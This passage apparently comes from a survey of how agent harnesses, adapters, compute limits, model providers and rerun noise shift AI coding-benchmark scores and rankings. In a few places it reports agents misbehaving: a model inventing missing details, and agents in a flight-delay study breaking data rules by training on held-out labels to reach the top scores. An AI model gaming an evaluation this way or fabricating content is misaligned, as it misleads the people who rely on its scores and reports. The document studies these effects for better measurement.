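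More features didn't always help. Claude-4.5-Opus passed 34.0% of trials in the simple loop and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework, which has many more features. The trajectories suggest this happened because on some tasks the model started many subagents, which are separate copies that work on parts of a task, without giving them the tools they needed. It then had to do the work itself with much of its context already used up, and it sometimes invented missing details. The drop is about five trials out of 75 per setting and may be partly chance, but the wasted subagents clearly show how a feature can hurt.

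### Parsing, errors and retries

The parser turns the model's text into an action, and a model can fail at this step even if it knows what to do. The smallest Nemotron model learned to call certain tools in training and kept calling them after Fan and colleagues removed them. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its shell-only trials ended after such a call, and the average trial shrank from 71 turns to 15. A harness that replied with a list of the available tools might have prevented some of these failures, but Fan and colleagues didn't test this.

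Their harness did return ordinary tool errors to the model, so a failed command never crashed the loop. It also ran a quick check after each edit to a Python file and added any problems, such as an undefined name, to the tool's result. The harness therefore did some of the error detection itself, and the model didn't have to run a test to find those mistakes. The experiments on error recovery showed that even the position of an error message in the conversation can change what a model does next.

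Some harnesses also intervene when an agent gets stuck. Fan and colleagues' harness sent a reminder after five identical calls in a row and ended the trial after eight identical failing calls. This saves money on hopeless attempts. But an agent might have a good reason to repeat a failing call, such as checking whether a slow server has started, and the rule could end its trial just before the server is ready.

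Neither of the two component studies isolated the effect of these features, because Fan and colleagues kept them fixed and Lewis changed them together with the context.

### Limits on output, steps and time

Limits on the length of tool output can hide a line the model needs. Fan and colleagues cut each tool result at 24,000 characters, which is plenty for a test report but may remove the important error from a long log. They also allowed at most 300 steps.

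Time limits vary widely, though most score tables omit them. On tasks from the SWE-bench family, Lewis allowed eight minutes per attempt, Ben Sghaier and colleagues allowed ten, and *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) allowed an hour. Elapsed time includes waiting for the model's replies, so a slower server can make the same model and harness fail a task they would otherwise pass.

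A tight limit mostly cuts off attempts that are already going badly. In the Qwen Code study, failed tasks used about 698,000 tokens on average and solved ones about 259,000. But those averages don't show how many failed attempts would have succeeded with more time, and some had presumably reached the ten-minute limit.

### Self-checks and the stopping rule

A harness can require a check before accepting a task as finished. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes such a harness for agents that operate desktop programs. The checker must give findings and a reason to end a task, but the harness verifies only that these are present. A confident, wrong verdict can therefore end a task that the agent could have completed. The same harness detects a save only if the agent used the keyboard shortcut, so an agent that saves through the menu may get a needless reminder.

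Harnesses also differ in how much control they leave to the model. *Pairing Matters* (2026) distinguishes harnesses in which the model chooses each action, such as OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, from those that take it through fixed phases. Some fixed-phase harnesses also determine when the work ends. A model in such a harness can pass without judging whether the job is done, so its score is not evidence of that skill.

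In extreme cases, a harness does so much that the choice of model hardly matters. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a case in which seven models submitted identical output because the harness had made all the important decisions. The grader also checked only the form of the output, so an invented set of records scored as high as the correct one.

### The adapter between harness and benchmark

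A general-purpose harness usually needs an adapter to run a benchmark. The adapter gives the agent its task, prepares the files and passes the result to the grader. Zheng and colleagues tested two adapters for OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, on 350 software repairs with the model GLM 5.1, and ran each adapter three times.

With the simple adapter, the model had to write its repair as a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. A wrong line number or a missing line break can make a patch unusable. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, and the software around it produced the patch.

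| Adapter | Patches that could not be applied | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 69.1% | 19.3% |
| Full | Under 1.5% | 71.2% |

Most of the 52-point difference comes from formatting. Among the patches that could be applied, about 62% solved the task with the simple adapter and about 72% with the full one. This comparison isn't quite fair, since short and easy repairs may be easier to write as patches. An evaluator who saw only the 19.3% score could easily have concluded that OpenClaw or GLM 5.1 was bad at repairing software.

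An adapter can also make scores too high. For 300 of these tasks, the container still held the project's later history, including the official repair. After Zheng and colleagues removed that history, none of the eight models they tested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by eight points.

### Memory and processor limits

The memory and processing power of the computer that runs the agent's commands also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the recommended amount and shut down its container as soon as it used more. The most generous setting had no limit, and its pass rate was six percentage points higher.

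The gain came mainly from agents using approaches that had been impossible with less memory, rather than from preventing crashes. Raising the limit to three times the recommendation cut infrastructure errors from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1%, but the pass rate didn't clearly change, because most of the trials that had crashed were failing anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the pass rate rose by almost four points.

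In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library. The memory limit therefore changes which habits lead to a high score, and its effect will differ between models.

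SWE-bench tasks need less memory, and giving them five times the usual amount raised the pass rate by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences of less than three points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

### The model provider

Several companies may offer the same open model, each on its own servers. In December 2025, Epoch AI tested whether the choice of provider affects a model's score, mainly using GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Every model's score depended on the provider. Answering the GPQA-Diamond questions requires no tools, so the differences can't come from an agent harness.

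Some providers refused requests because there were too many, while others returned empty or unfinished answers. Several cut replies off at a shorter length than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how much a model should reason never reached the provider, so the model scored the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI counted persistent errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it doesn't normally do for its published scores. A careful evaluator would catch many of these errors, but agents are especially likely to run into them because they call the model so often. If 1% of requests fail and a trial needs 50 requests, about 40% of trials will have at least one failure, and their results then depend on whether the harness retries the request.

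The programming interface can also change a score. MiniMax reported a 23-point difference in its model's τ-bench score between the company's own interface and the standard one that most evaluators use. This is the company's own figure, but the difference is larger than most gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### What benchmark papers disclose

Readers can allow for these effects only if evaluators describe their set-up. Moghadasi and Ghaderi examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it reported each of up to five items: the exact benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost, and a breakdown of failures. The average was 0.38 for the agent benchmark papers and 0.66 for the static benchmark papers.

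AgentBench scored highest among the agent benchmarks, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. None of the eight papers reported the tokens, money or time used to run the models. None fully described their harness either, mainly because they didn't identify the exact container image that agents worked in. Many gave no identifier, and others gave only a label that can later point to a different image.

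The harness category, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, raises the agent average in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, although they suggest the opposite. The agent papers averaged 0.44 in that category, and leaving it out lowers their overall average to 0.36. The gap between agent and static benchmarks comes from the other categories, especially cost and the exact version of the benchmark.

One person did all the scoring in a single pass. Moghadasi and Ghaderi think a second rater might change two or three of the scores. If three scores for agent papers each moved by half a point, their average would change by less than 0.04, so the gap would remain. A rater with a consistently different standard could change the average more, and four static benchmarks are a very small group for comparison. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how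 well people describe their harness when they report new results today.

The name of a harness often doesn't identify the software precisely enough. During the period that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied, Codex had about 12 releases a week and Qwen Code ten, so two evaluators who both write "Codex" may have used quite different software. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's form has entries for the version, system prompt, tools, stopping rule and container image, but none for memory or processor limits. Two evaluations could therefore both get a perfect score for disclosure and still differ in the settings that moved Anthropic's result by six points.

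## How far a harness swap moves a score, compared with a rerun

Two evaluators who use identical settings usually still get slightly different scores. A harness swap may also change the score, but one run in each harness doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the swap. To work that out, an evaluator has to know how much the score varies between runs with the same harness and settings.

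### How far chance can move a score

If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 7.5 points for 45 tasks and 2.2 points for 500. The true pass rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so a score of 50% on 45 tasks is compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 65%.

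This formula applies when the tasks are a random sample used to estimate how well the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. Scores from reruns on the same tasks vary less, because a task that the agent always solves adds no variation. If two independent runs of a configuration disagree on a share f of the n tasks, the standard deviation of one run's score is √(f/2n), and that of the difference between two runs is √(f/n). If f is 13%, the difference has a standard deviation of 5.4 points on 45 tasks and 1.7 points on 445. On 45 tasks, two runs of the same configuration will differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

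A paired comparison uses only the tasks on which two runs disagree, since a task that both pass or both fail gives no information about which harness is better. If the harnesses are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one. The chance that six disagreements all favour the same harness is then 2 × (1/2)^6, or 0.03, a p-value just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of the six goes the other way, the p-value rises to 0.22.

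Two harnesses can be expected to disagree on about six of 45 tasks. If all six favored the same harness, the scores would differ by 13 points, so most smaller differences on a set of this size can't be distinguished from chance. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

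### Running the same agent again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Two runs picked at random would differ by much less, about 1.7 points on average, based on the median standard deviation of 1.5 points.

Half of the configurations ran at temperature 0, where the model should always pick the most likely next word and so repeat itself exactly. They still varied from run to run about as much as the others. Servers process requests in batches and round numbers slightly differently from one batch to the next, which can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks.

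One different word can change the rest of an agent's run. At temperature 0, Qwen3-32B tried twice to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, looked at more of the code and solved the task.

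Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. Few published comparisons run each agent even close to nine times.

An agent's average score can also stay steady across reruns while the tasks it solves change. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the harness of that name, reports six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of SWE-bench tasks. Each run scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, but the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run. Scores on a single task can also vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 on the same claim in another.

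#### One task, 52 times

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in much greater depth. The agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so random guessing scores 0.5. They ran each of six model-harness pairings 52 times.

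Among the runs that kept to the rules, the median standard deviation within a pairing of model and harness was 0.0107, slightly more than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons of two harnesses on the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker harness scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two harnesses apart on this task would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

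In ten of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about data. In five, it trained the program on labelled data meant only for checking, and in the other five, the program used information from the whole batch of flights to predict each one. These ten runs included the seven highest scores. Excluding them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the gap between the pairings' averages. An evaluator who reports the best of many runs without reading them may therefore report a score achieved by breaking the rules.

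Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also cite Rabanser and colleagues (2026), who argue that a single success rate does not show how consistent, robust and predictable an agent is. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's own data contain a mild example. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, the harness pi had a slightly higher average than OpenCode, but its results varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.0125 against 0.0096. A user who can make only one attempt might reasonably prefer OpenCode.

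### Large gaps between harnesses

Some harness swaps move a score much further than any rerun. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks. On a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, it compares SWE-agent, a harness built for repairing software, with a generalist harness used on several benchmarks.

| Model | SWE-agent | Generalist harness | Gap in points |
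|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (low reasoning) | 54% | 6% | 48 |
| o3 | 46% | 0% | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 46% | 12% | 34 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 26% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 42% | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% | −6 |

Kapoor and colleagues could afford only a single run of most configurations, but chance is unlikely to explain the largest gaps. GPT-5 solved 23 tasks in SWE-agent and 6 in the generalist harness. Even if none of those 6 were among the 23, the case least favourable to SWE-agent, the p-value would be about 0.002. The six-task gap for Claude Opus 4.1 is much less certain, because it would be significant only if the generalist harness solved nothing that SWE-agent missed.

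The best-measured large gap comes from the study of randomness, in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran each model in two harnesses, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Over ten runs of 500 tasks in each harness, Devstral-2, a model trained for agentic coding, averaged 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym. Its worst nano-agent run (61.8%) was well above its best R2E-Gym run (37.0%), so the gap is certainly an effect of the harness, though the study doesn't explain it. R2E-Gym doesn't lower every model's score, since DeepSWE-preview, which was trained in it, scored three points higher there than in nano-agent.

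Swapping harnesses can also have a large effect on customer-service tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that switching among the four harnesses supplied with τ-bench shifted one model's average reward by up to 0.267, out of a maximum of 1. Many outcomes on this benchmark also change between reruns with the same harness, as GPT-4o's much lower pass^8 showed.

### Seven models in three production harnesses

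Liu and Han measured both harness swaps and reruns, using seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products with long system prompts, special file tools and automatic shortening of the history, none of which mini-SWE-agent has. Every model had at least one rerun, and five had reruns in all three harnesses. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified each configuration solved, with one number per run.

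| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11 and 11 | 15 and 13 | 11 and 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 and 14 (of 44) | 17 and 18 | 19 (of 43) and 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21 and 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18 and 18 | 20 and 18 | 22 and 19 |
| HY4-Preview | 21 and 24 | 26 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 and 27 | 21 and 20 | 24 and 23 |
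| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37 and 36 |

No harness scores highest in every case. Averaged over the seven models, the three harnesses' scores are within 1.5 points of each other, and none of the differences is significant. At the median, a harness swap changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the same share as a rerun.

A swap that changes the same share of outcomes as a rerun can still affect the score, because the score depends on the direction of those changes. On 447 tasks, 13% is about 58 tasks. If 29 of them go from fail to pass and 29 from pass to fail, the score stays the same. If 49 go one way and 9 the other, the score moves by nine points.

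Liu and Han tested the direction in two ways. First, they checked whether a harness solves the same tasks each time, using the two Qwen models on the hard problems. There were 12 cases in which only one harness of a pair solved the task in each run. The same harness solved it both times in five cases, and the successful harness changed in seven, which is roughly what chance would give. This is a small sample from only two models.

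Four models attempted the other 447 problems in all three harnesses, which gives 12 comparisons between two harnesses on one model. In eight of these, the 90% interval for the difference in score lay within five points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with an interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is stronger evidence than a non-significant difference on a small set, because it rules out an average difference of more than about a point in either direction.

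A single run can also mislead an evaluator into reporting a harness effect. In the first run, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, and the difference was statistically significant even after correction for multiple comparisons. With both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

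#### The exceptions

Two pairings showed larger effects. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 447 problems, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses. The likely cause is a limit on the length of a single model response. When a response hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode let the attempt end. This happened in 34 OpenCode trials, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han repeated the affected tasks with a higher limit, OpenCode's passes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 trials. This increase is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it (p = 0.076).

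With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard problems, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. Results were close across the two runs, but this is the largest of the 21 gaps in the table, and the largest of many noisy gaps usually overstates the true difference. On the 447 easier problems, the two harnesses were less than two points apart.

Liu and Han's main tests outside software repair used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with two runs in each harness. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the intervals excluded any difference of more than two points. On 150 data-analysis tasks, Claude Code had the highest score in the first run and the lowest in the second.

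### Two more comparisons with small differences

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks, once each. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 scored 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. The largest difference between harnesses for the same model is eight points, or four tasks, with a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points.

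Harnesses with similar totals failed in different ways. OpenHands-SDK more often finished with a wrong solution or ran out of turns, whereas OpenCode more often ran out of time. Their limits differed, though. All three harnesses had a 15-minute time limit, but only Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had a 40-turn limit.

In February 2026, METR checked whether its time horizons were too short because it hadn't used the companies' own coding harnesses. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, which is a simple loop. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

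METR then recalculated the horizons many times on random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is nearly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe, METR's own harness, may be somewhat better for GPT-5, but the difference wasn't significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

The comparison can't rule out a moderate difference, because time horizons are imprecise. It also tests Claude Code and Codex without a user, though people usually work with them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended an attempt by offering further help, when there was no one to reply.

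### Why the results disagree

Kapoor and colleagues found gaps of more than 40 points, while Liu and Han found gaps mostly under five. This might be because the harnesses differ in how general they are. In the leaderboard data, the specialised harness beat the generalist one in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers.

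But a specialised harness doesn't always help. On GAIA, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% in the generalist harness and 37.0% in one designed for research questions. With more reasoning, it scored 64.2% and 35.8%. METR's simple loop also did about as well as Claude Code. A general design can evidently work well, so generality can't be the whole reason that o3 solved nothing in the generalist harness.

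A faulty connection between the parts is a more likely cause of the most extreme gaps. A model that repairs 23 of 50 programs in one harness and none in another probably still has some programming skill in the second. Kapoor and colleagues don't diagnose this case, but the two adapters for OpenClaw showed that changing how an agent hands over its repair can move its score by more than 50 points. METR found that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks, and rescored those runs.

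Liu and Han removed one such fault before they began. OpenCode downloads its search program when it first needs it, which is impossible without internet access, so they installed the program in advance. That was the right decision for someone choosing a tool, because ordinary users have internet access and would never have this problem. But the small differences they found apply to harnesses that have been carefully connected to the benchmark, and published scores don't always come from such a set-up.

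Chance variation from single runs on small task sets can explain the middle-sized gaps. Researchers often report the span between the best and worst harness, which grows with the number of harnesses even if all of them are equally good. With 50 tasks and 13% of outcomes changing between reruns, three identical harnesses would span about six points on average, and six would span about nine. Vats and Golev's spans of two and eight points are what we would expect from three equally good harnesses. Chance variation of this size is far too small to explain GPT-5's 34-point gap or Devstral-2's 29-point gap.

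Smaller gains could come from selective publication alone. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good versions of a harness, runs each once on SWE-bench Verified and announces the best result. If scores vary between reruns with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the announced result will on average be about 2.3 points above the true average. Liu and Han cite an advertisement in which Zhipu AI credits its own harness with a 2.4-point gain over Claude Code on the same model. There is no evidence that Zhipu chose its result this way, but a gain of that size should be reported with a rerun for comparison. Developers rarely publish results for the versions they abandon, so the overall effect of this selection is unknown.

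The remaining explanation is that stronger models depend less on their harness. Some evidence fits this. Claude Opus 4.1 had one of the smaller gaps on the leaderboard, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the hard problems in every harness. Claude Opus 5.5 also passed more than 93% of the easier problems in every harness, but scores that high leave little room for a difference. However, GPT-5 lost 34 points even though it was a leading model when Kapoor and colleagues tested it, and Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models in its study, had by far the largest gap.

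A model's strength is also hard to separate from its familiarity with a harness. Developers increasingly train models to use tools in particular formats, and the builders of production harnesses have had time to adapt them to popular models. A strong model may do well in all three of Liu and Han's harnesses because it has learned to work in similar ones, and still do badly in an unusual one. To test this, an evaluator could run strong and weak models in both familiar and newly written harnesses, and rerun each combination.

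For now, swapping between established, properly connected harnesses rarely changes the same model's score by more than five points, and a larger difference probably has a specific cause, such as OpenCode's handling of long responses. With a new harness or a hastily written adapter, the score can change by tens of points, and the first thing to check is whether the agent's work reaches the grader intact.

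### What a swap does to the cost

Changing the harness can change the cost of a run even when it has no clear effect on the score. In Liu and Han's runs on the hard problems, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per trial than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but 3.2 to 4.0 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With the GLM model, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

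Most of the cost comes from sending the same text again and again. Suppose the system prompt and tool definitions take up P tokens, each step adds g tokens to the history, and the model takes K steps. If the harness never shortens the history, the total input is

input = K × P + g × K(K − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps and the second with its square. Here is the formula applied to DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hard problems, with Liu and Han's measurements:

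| Harness | P | g | K | Estimated input per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 16,600 | 1,308 | 104 | 8.7 million tokens |
| mini-SWE-agent | 800 | 1,037 | 141 | 10.3 million tokens |
| OpenCode | 7,000 | 1,116 | 88 | 4.9 million tokens |

The estimates are rough because they combine averages and medians from trials of very different lengths. They still explain why Mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite having by far the shortest prompt. The model took more steps in it and sent the growing history again at each one.

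Vats and Golev report a much larger difference. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose with both models. But Goose's 28,142 tokens per solved task with Qwen 3.6 Plus is only about 750 tokens per turn. That seems too few for a harness that resends its instructions every turn, so Goose may not be counting all its input. Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap. OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK count tokens in the same way, and their ratio of tokens per solved task was 1.4 with one model and 1.8 with the other.

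Using more tokens doesn't reliably raise a score. Vats and Golev cite results from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% in one harness and 57.8% in another. The lower-scoring harness used 65 times as many input tokens.

The price of those tokens depends on caching. Providers charge less for text at the start of a prompt that they have just processed, but the discount varies widely. The vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the full price for such text, and DeepSeek charges 3.3%. To get the discount, a harness has to send its prompts in a form that the provider's cache can match. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, the same job on the same model cost $0.08 a run in pi and $1.86 in Claude Code at list prices, mostly because the provider served much less of Claude Code's input from its cache. The gap might have been much smaller with a different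 provider. The leaderboard costs reported by Kapoor and colleagues overstate the cost of running SWE-agent, because they count cached text at full price.

A cheaper harness also leaves money for more attempts. A user could run three GLM-5.3-Flash trials in OpenCode for the price of one in Claude Code. In the flight-delay study, keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching from GLM-5.3-Flash to the larger GLM-5.3. The agents in that study could compare their attempts on a labelled set of flights. A user without such a check, for example one with three different repairs for the same bug, still has to work out which attempt to keep.

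## Whether model rankings survive a change of harness

Switching harnesses can change every model's score without changing their ranking. The ranking changes only when the switch helps some models more than others, and an evaluator can detect that only by running several models in several harnesses.

### How an interaction reverses a ranking

Researchers usually write the score of a configuration as a sum:

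score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction

A model's effect is the difference between its average across the harnesses and the overall average, and a harness's effect is the same thing for a harness. The interaction is whatever the other terms don't explain. Here are two invented models in two invented harnesses:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
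| Model A | 51% | 53% | 52% |
| Model B | 39% | 57% | 48% |
| Average | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Model A has an effect of +2 points and harness Y an effect of +5, so without an interaction A would score 57% in Y. It scores 53%, so the interaction is −4 points. In a two-by-two table, the interaction has the same size in every cell and only its sign changes. A would lead by four points in both harnesses without the interaction, but it actually leads by 12 points in X and trails by four in Y.

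With two models and two harnesses, the ranking reverses exactly when the interaction between model and harness is larger than the model effect (here, 4 versus 2). The harness effect is the largest of the three, but it does not contribute to the reversal. Evidence that scores vary more across harnesses than across models therefore does not by itself show that rankings are unreliable.

Some interactions also appear only because scores are measured in percentages. Suppose a harness raises one model from 50% to 73% and another from 90% to 96%. The first gains 23 percentage points and the second gains 6, but both gain about one unit of log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. An interaction of this kind can't reverse a ranking, because converting percentages to log-odds keeps the scores in the same order.

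### A grid in which the harness mattered more

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the harness often matters more than the model on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability. Its main experiment ran three models in three purpose-built harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal harness kept the whole history and had no retries or checks. The improved harness summarised older steps, offered fewer tools and retried failed calls. The full harness also checked the agent's work at every step, watched for loops and could return the agent to an earlier state.

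| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance of one model's scores across the harnesses averaged 18.48 squared points, 7.8 times the average variance of 2.37 between models within one harness. The paper also compared each pair of models across each pair of harnesses, and the order of the two models reversed in six of the nine comparisons.

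The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are in the grid. The three models were chosen because they were almost level on a coding leaderboard, with scores of 45.4, 45.3 and 44.6, so a small variance between them is to be expected. But the harnesses were built to differ. If the grid had included a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every harness, the ratio would have been about 0.2 instead of 7.8.

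The paper limits its claim to comparable models and doesn't present 7.8 as a universal figure. It also concedes that its only way to establish which models are comparable is to use leaderboards, whose scores also depend on harnesses. The grid supports a narrower claim, that replacing a bare harness with a well-equipped one can matter more than choosing between models already known to be about equal.

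The six reversals are weaker evidence than they seem. Three involve a gap of half a point, which is one outcome in 200, and the other three involve gaps of at most 2.5 points. If the models were equally good in every harness, chance alone would reverse about half of the nine comparisons.

The two runs of each combination never differed by more than one point. If 13% of outcomes change between reruns, as in Liu and Han's study, two runs on 100 tasks should differ by about three points on average. It isn't obvious why the paper's runs were so much steadier. Even a perfectly repeatable score on 100 tasks wouldn't show which of two nearly equal models is better on other tasks.

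The paper's evidence from public leaderboards has a similar problem. In the standard harness for SWE-bench Pro, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other, while Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it moved to Claude Code. But models at the top of a leaderboard are likely to have similar scores, so the harness's effect looks large when compared with the differences between them.

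### Leaderboards in which the model mattered more

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reached nearly the opposite result from 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. The method treats each run's ability as a sum and compares it with the difficulty of the task:

log-odds of success = model + harness + pairing − difficulty

Across all the runs, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38% and the specific pairing of the two for 9%. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the data can't separate the two effects for those models. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two harnesses and every harness with at least two models. In those runs, the model accounted for 81% of the variance, the harness for 14% and the pairing for 5%.

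These figures are imprecise because they come from only ten models and ten harnesses. The interval is 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the harness. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a better mixture of model-harness pairings, and its 143 runs gave 88%, 8% and 4%, with an interval of 82% to 93% for the model.

The choice of models also matters here, in the other direction. The SWE-bench runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, so some of the models are years apart and are likely to differ greatly. The Terminal-Bench runs cover only eight months, but those models also vary widely. On tasks that an average model solves half the time, a model one standard deviation better would solve about 82%.

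Some harnesses still suited one model better than another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in an agent from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in that agent, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. However, when two models had both run in the same two harnesses, their order reversed in only two of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps.

The 5% of variance attributed to pairings probably overstates how much models and harnesses interact, because it also includes run-to-run noise and differences between versions of a harness with the same name. Bad data can inflate the figure much further. Bulut found two runs whose files marked all or most tasks as failed, although their reported scores were above 50%. Including these runs would have made the variance due to pairings more than five times as large.

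*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) left out the pairing term. It added a model's ability to a harness's ability to predict the results of pairings that the method had never seen. On SWE-bench Verified, the method gave a success a higher predicted probability than a failure 93% of the time. A baseline that used only the difficulty of each task did so 85% of the time, so the 93% is weaker support for simple addition than it seems. Most of the predictable variation in results comes from differences between tasks, so a method can predict outcomes well and still put two close models in the wrong order.

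Bulut predicted pass rates on SWE-bench Verified for 36 new pairings of model and harness, and the predictions were wrong by 7.4 points on average. Using the same model's average in other harnesses gave an error of 7.2 points, so knowing the harness didn't improve the prediction. An error of seven points is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

*How good is your harness?* disagrees with Bulut about Terminal-Bench 2.0. It reports that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. Part of the disagreement may come from using different measures. A share of variance reflects the whole spread of models, including the weak ones, while the gain from picking the best depends mainly on the strongest models.

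### Percentages of different totals

In the harness study for SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues ran the models GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling in the harnesses mini-SWE-agent, pi and OpenCode. The task explained 31.7% of the variance, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29% and their interaction 0.36%, so even the choice of model seems to have mattered little. The other 65.0% was variation from one trial to the next.

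As in Srinivasan's analysis of single attempts, the percentages are small because the total includes variation between tasks and between trials. Excluding both leaves 3.30% of the total. The model accounts for 80% of that, the harness for 9% and their interaction for 11%, which is close to Bulut's result.

| Data | What the percentages divide | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, three similar models, three purpose-built harnesses | Variance of nine average scores | 3% | 88% | 9% |
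| SWE-bench Verified, 35 public runs | Variance of ability in log-odds | 81% | 14% | 5% |
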